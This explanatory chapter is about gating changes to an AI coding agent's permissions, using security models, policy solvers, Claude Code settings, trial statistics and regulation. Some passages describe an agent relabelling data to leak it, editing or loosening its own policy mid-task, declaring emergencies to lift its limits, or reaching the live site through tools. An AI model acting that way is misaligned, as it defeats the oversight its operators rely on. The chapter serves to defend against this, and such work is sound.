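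The check is fast, but it leaves out detail. RUN requires both the "edit" and "start" rights, and the take-grant rules can't directly express that combination. If the shop treated "start" as a form of "take", the check would report a leak after the April grant even without the March one.

### System Z and tranquility

It isn't enough for a shop to check that its system obeys the rules at every moment. The American computer scientist John McLean showed this using a model that David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed for military computers in the 1970s.

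The Bell-LaPadula model gives every program and file a security level. A program may only read files at or below its own level, write to files at its own level, and append to files at or above it. These limits should keep secrets from reaching people without clearance. The access matrix must also permit each access. Under this model, a system is secure if it meets these rules in every state it passes through.

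*Reasoning About Security Models* (McLean, 1987) describes System Z, which has only one operation. When a program asks for access to a file, System Z lowers every program and file to the lowest security level, records the permission in the access matrix and allows the access. Every program can therefore get access to every file, yet System Z never breaks the rules, because a secret file is no longer classified as secret by the time anyone reads it.

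McLean concluded that a definition of security has to cover changes as well as states. Under his stricter definition, a system can't change a level and grant an access in the same step, and a new level must be consistent with any access already in progress. This rules out System Z, but it doesn't restrict who may change levels. A program that could lower them one at a time, while nobody was using the files, could still reach the same result.

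The principle that restricts such changes is called *tranquility*. Strong tranquility keeps security levels fixed while the system is running. Weak tranquility lets them change as long as the change doesn't violate the security policy. McLean thought a model with no exceptions to tranquility would be too restrictive to be practical.

An agent's policy can have the same weakness as System Z. If the shop's agent could change data labels, it could mark a file of customer records as public and then upload it. The log would show the upload of a public file, and an audit that compared each action with the policy in force at the time would find no violation. The same would happen if the agent could edit the policy. The policy should therefore stay fixed during a task, or at least the agent should be unable to change it.

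Agent systems differ in how far they follow this principle. In SEAgent, Ji and colleagues give each agent, tool and database fixed labels, which is close to strong tranquility, although a user can loosen the policy during a task by choosing "Always allow". Labels on files are harder to keep constant because a file's contents change. Tether's labels follow the content, so a file's label can become less strict when public data replaces the file's contents. Tether doesn't include an action that declares data less sensitive, though Sistla and colleagues say they could easily add one. If they did, the policy would need to restrict who could use it.

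### Comparing two policies by hand

Comparing an old policy with a new one is much easier than predicting how rights will spread. A program translates both policies into logical formulas and asks whether any request satisfies

new policy allows it **and** old policy does not

It passes this formula to a solver, which either finds a request that makes it true or proves that none exists. Amazon's Zelkova does this for access policies in the company's cloud.

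Suppose the shop's agent may edit any file in the checkout folder except logging.json, which controls what the shop logs. A developer wants the agent to work on delivery charges too, so she adds the shipping folder to the rule. In doing so, she limits the exception to "logging.json in the checkout folder", forgetting that the shipping folder has a file with the same name.

- Old: the folder is checkout, and the file isn't logging.json.
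- New: the folder is checkout or shipping, and the file isn't logging.json in checkout.

Five cases cover every possible edit.

| Folder | File | Old policy | New policy | Newly allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | logging.json | Refuse | Refuse | No |
| Checkout | Any other | Allow | Allow | No |
| Shipping | logging.json | Refuse | Allow | Yes, by mistake |
| Shipping | Any other | Refuse | Allow | Yes, as intended |
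| Elsewhere | Any | Refuse | Refuse | No |

The solver works with conditions on file names, so it doesn't need to try each one. It will report that the new policy allows more than the old one, but its example might be an ordinary shipping file, which the developer would expect. She should therefore write down the change she intends, "any shipping file except logging.json", and ask whether the new policy allows anything beyond the old policy and that change. The only example the solver can then give is shipping's logging.json.

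She can also check whether the old policy allowed anything that the new one refuses. Here it didn't, so the change won't block any edits that used to work.

Such comparisons are practical on a large scale. Neha Rungta of AWS reported in 2022 that Zelkova's use had grown from a thousand solver queries a day to a billion in five years. That growth doesn't show how long a complicated policy takes to check, and one query doesn't necessarily correspond to one policy change.

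### Checks for agent policies in 2026

AWS also developed Cedar, an open-source policy language. According to AWS, people can read Cedar policies and software can analyse them by automated reasoning. AWS's AgentCore service uses these policies to control agents' tool calls through its gateway. The newsletter Runtime reports that companies are turning to Cedar to manage what agents may do. Tools for comparing policies are therefore available for some commercial agents, but it is unclear how many companies use them before changing a permission.

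NVIDIA has built similar checks into OpenShell, its sandbox for agents, and describes a Policy Prover that verifies which permissions a policy grants. In *feat(prover): add native Rust policy prover with Z3 solver*, the developer zredlined proposes a version that checks whether data can leave a sandbox and whether the agent can write somewhere despite a policy meant to be read-only. These checks are more useful than a list of permissions because they show the consequences of a policy. The prover considers both the policy's rules for the programs in the sandbox and what those programs can do.

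As InfoQ (2026) explains, Cedar evaluates each request separately, regardless of what happened before. This makes it easier to analyse, but it can't express the shop's ban on uploads after reading customer data. AWS's newer language, Dogwood, adds conditions about earlier events. But Sistla and colleagues report that the formal checks for Cedar and OpenShell cover only single actions, and that Dogwood has no proofs about whole sequences. They are comparing these tools with their own, but others can check this technical distinction.

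For the shop's two grants, a comparison of single actions in April would show that the agent can now start the deployment service. It wouldn't show that the agent can now deploy to the live site, because that takes an edit followed by a start. The shop would need to compare the policies and also check what the rights allow in combination.

Tether can do both in principle. Sistla and colleagues rank one policy as looser than another if it allows everything the other allows, in every possible state of the system. They also let one policy *require* another, and no added rule can override the required policy. If the shop puts its ban on deleting databases in a required policy, adding permissions elsewhere won't lift the ban. Someone would have to change the required policy or remove the requirement.

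For other rules, somebody has to prove that the revised policy still works. While developing their 24 rules, Sistla and colleagues had a language model propose revisions, tested them on recorded runs, and checked each one against their seven safety statements. A language model also wrote the proofs or looked for a sequence of actions that broke a statement. The model didn't have to be trustworthy, because Lean would reject any faulty proof.

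This doesn't contradict the 1976 result, which rules out an algorithm that works for every system. People can still prove things about a particular policy. But they may find neither a proof nor a counterexample, and the shop would then have to decide about the change without an answer.

### What a check leaves out

A check on a written policy can find only effects that the policy or its model describes. The shop's two grants looked dangerous because someone had written the RUN command, which records that whoever edits a script controls what it does when it runs. Without that command, the same analysis would have found the matrix safe.

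Many of an agent's tools have this problem. The shop's policy treats "run tests" as one permission, but the tests are programs that the agent can edit. Whether the agent can use them to reach the live site depends on the account and network the tests use, which an "allow tests" rule doesn't specify. A solver can therefore prove that a new policy adds no permissions even if somebody has meanwhile given the test account access to the live site.

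Designers can narrow this gap by giving tools fewer ways to act. AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* describes Rex, a system whose scripting language has no built-in access to the machine. Scripts can reach files or services only through operations that Rex provides, and Rex checks each operation against a Cedar policy. A script meant to read a log therefore can't do something else just because its account is allowed to. Developers still have to define the operations correctly, and an agent that needs ordinary programs can't do all its work in such a restricted language.

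Comparing a new policy with the old one also doesn't show whether the shop's old policy was right. If the old policy let the agent send customers' home addresses to the payment company, a new policy that does the same will pass the comparison. Proving that the new policy satisfies a separate safety statement is more informative, but somebody has to choose the right statement.

McLean had made this point about the Bell-LaPadula model two years before he published System Z. The model's supporters relied on a theorem which says, roughly, that a system stays secure if it starts secure and no step makes it insecure. In *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula*, McLean reversed the model's rule on writing, so that programs could copy secrets into unclassified files. He then proved the same theorem for the altered model. The theorem holds for almost any definition of "secure",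 including definitions that allow such leaks.

Choosing the rules can take longer than checking them. Sistla and colleagues note that the security community needed about five years to develop practical policies for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux. The shop's policy is far smaller, but its developers still have to decide which outcomes to prevent before a solver can help. For the live site, they might write, "The agent can't cause a deployment without a developer's approval, whichever program carries it out." This rule covers deployments the agent triggers through the deployment service, which a rule against the agent calling the deployment tool would miss.

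## What should a request to loosen a limit have to pass?

A request to loosen a limit should have to pass a *change gate*, a fixed set of conditions that a change must meet before it takes effect. Software can list what a new policy would allow, but somebody has to decide whether to allow it. At the online shop, a developer now wants the agent to deploy to the live site without approval. The shop needs to decide who can approve this change, what evidence she must provide and how long the permission lasts.

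### Who may change a limit

The agent must be unable to change its own policy, and the developer shouldn't approve her own request. She saves time when a deployment doesn't have to wait, but customers bear much of the harm from a bad deployment.

Accountants deal with this conflict through *separation of duties*, which means no single person can carry out every step of a sensitive transaction. A clerk may both prepare payment vouchers and issue cheques, but he can't issue a cheque for a voucher he prepared.

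In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney applied this idea to computer systems. They argued that military security rules mostly protect secrets and neglect fraud and error in records, which businesses worry about more. In their model, people can change important data only through certified programs, and a list records who may run which program on which data. Only someone who certifies the programs may change that list, and that person may not run them. According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, their paper prompted a workshop that October to develop a model of integrity.

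The shop would therefore have someone who doesn't use the agent set its permissions. With 20 developers, it can give this role to its operations manager. A firm of two can't spare anyone, but the partners can approve each other's requests and never their own, as the clerks do.

A second approver helps only if she checks the change herself. Suppose each of two reviewers would miss 30% of harmful changes. If they check independently, they both miss only 9%, but if the second signs whatever the first has signed, they still miss 30%. Two developers with the same deadline would probably miss closer to 30%. The second approver should be someone responsible for what the change could damage, such as customers' orders.

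### How Claude Code divides the authority

Claude Code reads its settings from five levels. Anthropic explains that when two levels give different values for the same setting, Claude Code usually uses the value from the higher level.

| Level, highest first | Who sets it | What it affects | Can it start a session in auto or bypass mode? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed | The organisation | Every machine that receives the policy | Yes |
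| Command line | Whoever starts the session | That session | Yes |
| Project local | The developer, or Claude Code when she grants a standing permission | Her copy of one project | No |
| Shared project | Whoever can change the project's shared files | Everyone who copies the project | No |
| User | The developer | All her projects on that machine | Yes |

A shared project file is distributed with the code, so if it could switch on bypass mode, a project's author could remove the approval prompts for everyone who opened the project. Claude Code has ignored this setting in shared project files since version 2.1.257, but earlier versions applied it.

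Claude Code also treats a project file's rules differently depending on whether they tighten or loosen the policy. Deny and ask rules apply immediately, while allow rules in a shared file apply only after the developer confirms that she trusts the folder.

Claude Code merges lists of permissions instead of applying the order in the table, so a developer can add her own allow rules to the organisation's. When she answers a command prompt with "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves an allow rule in her local project file. Nobody else has to approve the rule, and colleagues won't normally see it, because Claude Code keeps that file out of the shared code.

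An ask rule from the organisation still takes priority over her allow rule. The shop should therefore write its approval requirement for deployments as an explicit ask rule at the managed level. If it relies on the ordinary prompt, a developer can remove the requirement with one click.

An organisation can also make Claude Code ignore all permission rules set below the managed level. A sample policy from Anthropic does this and disables bypass mode. Anthropic's *Managed settings* advises administrators who choose this option to move any deny and ask rules they rely on to the managed level, since Claude Code would otherwise ignore those too.

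Some mistakes in a managed policy make it stricter. If Claude Code can't read the value of a lock, such as the one that disables bypass mode, it uses the strict setting. If it can't read a list of denials, it also suspends the permissions next to that list. But if the operating system denies Claude Code access to the policy file and the organisation has no other policy in place, sessions start without a managed policy. Administrators can use the status command to check which policy is in force on a machine.

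*Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) describes managed policy as the only layer of control that a user can't unset, but this is true only of users with ordinary accounts. Anthropic notes that a developer with administrator rights on her machine can edit the policy, and an agent running with those rights might be able to do so too.

Claude Code also protects its own configuration folder and other files, such as those that run when a command line starts. When the agent tries to write to them, Claude Code asks the user in manual mode and sends the request to the reviewing model in auto mode. It refuses the write in "don't ask" mode and allows it in bypass mode. Anthropic says an allow rule can't approve these writes in advance.

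However, the prompt includes an option to let Claude edit its own settings for the rest of the session. Claude Code reloads most settings while it runs, so a developer who chooses it may let the agent loosen its policy mid-task. The shop should keep important limits in managed settings and run the agent under an account that can't edit those settings.

### The parts of a change gate

A gate should delay loosening but let tightening take effect at once. If the shop discovers that the agent can read customers' passwords, a week of review would leave them exposed for another week. A mistaken tightening usually just blocks some work, although it can do real harm if it blocks an emergency response. If the new limit turns out to be a mistake, the shop can let an approver restore the old one quickly, because it already has evidence about the old limit.

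A change that tightens one rule and loosens another should be split in two. The tightening can then take effect while the loosening goes through these steps:

1. The developer writes down which limit she wants to change, what work it holds up and why the risk is now acceptable. "There are too many prompts" explains the cost of the limit but leaves out the risk.
2. She attaches a comparison of the old and new policies, with a list of every newly allowed action. She also checks what the change allows in combination with the agent's existing permissions.
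3. She provides test results from a copy of the shop's systems. The shop decides what counts as a failure before the tests begin.
4. A second person, who doesn't benefit from the change, approves or refuses it.
5. The agent uses the new permission on a small number of tasks first.
6. The permission expires on a set date unless somebody renews it.
7. The old limit returns automatically if something goes wrong or the conditions behind the approval change.

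Organisations can already run small trials with Claude Code by deploying a different managed policy to each group of developers. Anthropic recommends confirming that a policy has loaded on one machine before sending it to the rest.

Expiry is harder to find in current products. Wang and colleagues point out that "always allow" clicks and session-wide permissions only widen an agent's boundaries, and that there is no principled way to narrow them again. Settings passed to Claude Code on the command line lapse at the end of the session, but its saved permissions carry over to later ones. Without an end date, a temporary loosening can last for years, as Citigroup's did.

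With an expiry date, a looser limit ends unless somebody justifies renewing it, so nobody has to notice that it should end. But if renewal takes one click, people will probably click without thinking. A renewal request should have to include the record from the last period, including how often the agent used the permission and how many of its actions people had to undo.

The harness or another enforced control should restore the old limit automatically, because a calendar reminder depends on a person who may be busy or have left the company. The shop should also test this by setting a harmless permission to expire soon and checking that the harness asks for approval once it has expired.

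Michael and Roesner found that little research on agents covers how users change their policies over time, so the case for the gate rests mainly on experience in other fields.

### How many clean trials are enough?

A test without failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. It only rules out rates at which a clean test would have been unlikely. If the agent fails in a share *p* of trials and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that a clean test can't rule out with 95% confidence, the shop solves

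(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| To show a failure rate below | Clean trials needed | Time at 10 deployments a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 7 months |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | Nearly 6 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 58 years |

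The shop can't wait six years, so it has to run most of its trials on a copy of the site. The trials can replay old requests, but they count only if the copy behaves like the real site and the agent uses the same model, tools and instructions.

A single failure raises the bound from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the shop would then need about 4,700 trials in total to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. Even an agent that fails only once in 10,000 trials has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995, so the fair response to a failure is to extend the test under a rule chosen in advance.

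Rewording the agent's instructions and retesting until the agent passes is unfair, because it may pass by chance. An agent that fails once in 100 trials has about a 5% chance of getting through a test of 299 trials without a failure. If the developer tests ten versions of the instructions and none of them changes the failure rate, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The developer can reword the instructions freely during development, but the final version needs a fresh test.

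The trials also have to cover different kinds of task. An agent's failures often cluster in particular kinds, so 3,000 repeats of one price change would provide very little evidence about how it handles a change to the returns page.

### The request to deploy without approval

The developer's first request would let the agent deploy anything. Last year the agent proposed 520 deployments and people refused 14, most of which affected prices or payments. They refused none of the 210 that changed only text and pictures. The operations manager therefore asks her to submit a narrower request as well.

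| Condition | Deploy anything | Deploy changes to text and pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Approval takes three hours on average | The same delay, and people refused none of these last year |
| Newly allowed actions | Changes to prices, payments and logging | Also a template that the checkout uses, which she removes from the request |
| Test evidence | 14 refusals in 520 deployments | No failures in 299 trials on a copy of the site |
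| Operations manager's decision | Refuses | Agrees to a trial |
| Trial | None | 20 deployments by two developers |
| Expiry | None | 90 days |
| Automatic return | None | After any harmful deployment, or when the model or deployment service changes |

Suppose a review costs $10, including the delay, and a bad change to text costs $200 to fix. If fewer than 1 in 100 deployments fail, the expected loss is less than $2 per deployment, so the review isn't worth its cost.

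A bad change to the checkout might cost $20,000. If reviewers catch every fault, a $10 review is worthwhile unless the failure rate is below 1 in 2,000. Showing that the rate is that low would take about 6,000 trials without a failure. Judging by last year's refusals, the rate seems closer to 1 in 37.

Comparing the policies also has to take into account the permissions the agent was given earlier. If the agent can still edit the deployment script and start the deployment service, it can get around the restriction to text and pictures. The shop immediately removes the agent's permission to edit the script, since that is a tightening. It also makes the deployment service check which files have changed and hold everything except text and pictures for approval.

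The live trial is useful because the live site may differ from the copy. For example, the live site may keep showing customers an old version of a page after the agent has updated it. The trial can't add much to the estimate of the failure rate, because twenty clean deployments would by themselves rule out only rates above about 14%.

If the agent's supplier releases a new model on day 60, the service goes back to requesting approval. The shop has already done the work of preparing the test, so it can easily rerun the 299 trials overnight and restore the permission the next day if none fail and the operations manager agrees.

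### Emergency access

Some changes can't wait for the usual checks, such as letting the agent take down a page that exposes customers' addresses. The shop can give whoever is on call an emergency permission to allow them. It starts at once, covers a few named actions and ends after two hours. Using it alerts a second person, and the next working day somebody who wasn't involved reviews what was done.

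The emergency permission must leave the logs on, and it can't include the right to change the policy permanently. The agent also can't be the one to decide that there is an emergency, because it could then lift its own limits whenever a task seemed urgent.

People abuse emergency access mostly because it is quicker. If normal approval takes five days and emergency access takes a minute, a developer with a deadline has a reason to call the deadline an emergency. She may then renew the permission every two hours, or share the emergency account with colleagues. The later review is easy to neglect because the problem is over and nobody is waiting for an answer.

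The shop can make this harder by refusing a second emergency permission until somebody has reviewed the first, though the operations manager can make an exception in a real crisis. It should also record how often people use emergency permissions and why. If they use one every week for the same job, either the job needs a proper permission or the normal gate is too slow.

### Gates in law

Customers who trade through a US stockbroker's direct access to an exchange can't simply raise their own limits to place larger orders. In 2010 the SEC, the country's securities regulator, adopted Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers with direct access to have controls that block certain orders before they reach the exchange. These are orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) requires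 the broker to keep the controls under its "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions.

Later SEC staff guidance on the exceptions, as summarised by National Law Review, lets a broker hand certain regulatory controls to a client only if the client is also a broker-dealer, is better placed than the broker to run them and isn't trading for its own account. The last condition is another example of separation of duties, because a firm that trades for itself gains from a looser limit.

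According to SEC staff, the rule also requires firms to restrict the trading technology to authorised people and make sure that surveillance staff receive immediate reports of completed trades. FINRA, the industry body that supervises US brokers, asks firms in its publication *Market Access Rule* how they train traders to request one-off changes to credit limits and how they use tests of the controls in the chief executive's annual certification.

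Since December 2022, US law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve changes to a medical device in advance, by authorising a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. Under the FDA's guidance for AI-enabled software, first finalised in December 2024, the plan should describe the planned changes, include a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan, but it must take any other significant change back to the FDA.

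The shop could use the same approach by agreeing now that the agent can deploy changes to category pages after another 299 clean trials. The developer would then know exactly what to show, and the operations manager could think about the risk before anyone is in a hurry. The weak point is that the person who wants the change also runs the tests, so somebody else should check a sample of the results.

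The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in hiring or medical devices. The Act requires a new assessment after a *substantial modification*. This is a change after release that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. Systems that continue to learn can change without a new assessment if the provider specified the changes in advance and the original assessment covered them. A company that substantially modifies somebody else's high-risk system takes on the provider's legal duties.

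The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so removing an approval step from such a system could count as a substantial modification. Under an amendment in force since July 2026, the duties for high-risk systems begin on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The shop's coding agent probably isn't high-risk, so under the Act the shop could set its own deployment rule.

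### Gates for training frontier models

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that AI developers produce a *safety case* before continuing frontier training. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. Nuclear and railway engineers have long used them. A safety case puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead, whereas a company that stops only after a warning relies on somebody finding the problem first.

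A safety case can still be wrong, and its writers have an incentive to be optimistic, so outside evaluators could help. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

These evaluators would be most useful if they could delay a decision as well as comment on it. An evaluator who can only report may still embarrass a company into waiting, but the company alone still approves its own request. Both commitments are also voluntary, so the companies could withdraw them under pressure, as Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause.

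### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing loosened a limit on an automatic system late in the development of the 737 MAX and didn't update the safety documents to match. The system, MCAS, pushed the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing first designed it for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. That version could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees, and only when the wing's angle to the airflow and the force on the aircraft both met the conditions for activation.

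In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. It raised the maximum movement to 2.5 degrees, more than four times the original figure, and removed the condition about force. A faulty reading from one angle sensor could now set off the system repeatedly while the reading stayed wrong.

The US Transportation Department's Inspector General reported in June 2020 that Boeing didn't give the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certification documents detailing this change. FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training said they didn't. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, found in October 2019 that Boeing hadn't consistently updated the safety assessment as MCAS changed.

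Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake, and assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. But according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's recommendations of September 2019, Boeing's simulator tests didn't include the failure that later occurred, in which a false reading from the angle-of-attack sensor also set off other cockpit warnings.

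In October 2018 a faulty sensor activated MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019 after another false reading. The two crashes killed 346 people. Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash lists several causes besides the change to MCAS, including a badly calibrated sensor and missing information in the pilots' manuals.

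Aviation already had a demanding approval process, with independent reviewers and written assessments. It failed partly because information about the change was scattered and some reviewers were still working from the old limit. The same thing would happen at the shop if the operations manager approved "changes to text" and a developer later added the checkout template. The deployment service should therefore refuse any policy that differs from the version she approved, even if the change seems minor to the person making it.

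Before the FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, Boeing tightened the limits on MCAS by making it compare both angle sensors, act only once per event and leave the pilots enough control to overcome it.

### When a gate is too slow

A slow gate, like too many prompts, can push developers into bypass mode.

A thorough approval process can stop fewer harmful changes than a quicker, less thorough one if people bypass it more often. Suppose the thorough process catches 90% of the harmful changes it reviews but takes two weeks, and people bypass it for half of all changes. If harmful changes are equally common among reviewed and unreviewed changes, it stops 45% of them, while a quicker process that catches only 60% but reviews 95% of all changes stops 57%.

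This argument supports a quicker approval process better than it supports having none. The shop can save most of the time by requiring fewer steps when less is at stake. Permission to run another code formatter needs a reason, a comparison and an expiry date, and a colleague can approve it in minutes. Permission to issue refunds needs every step. The shop can also keep its tests ready to run and set a deadline for the approver, after which the request goes to her deputy. If nobody answers, the old limit should stay in force.

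Some delay is useful, since an hour's wait may give someone time to notice that a rule covers the wrong folder. The shop also can't remove every reason to avoid the gate, so it has to block the ways around it. Anthropic points out that managed settings control only Claude Code, so a developer could use another agent instead. If the live site accepts deployments only from the deployment service, and the service checks for approval, she still needs approval to deploy after switching agents.
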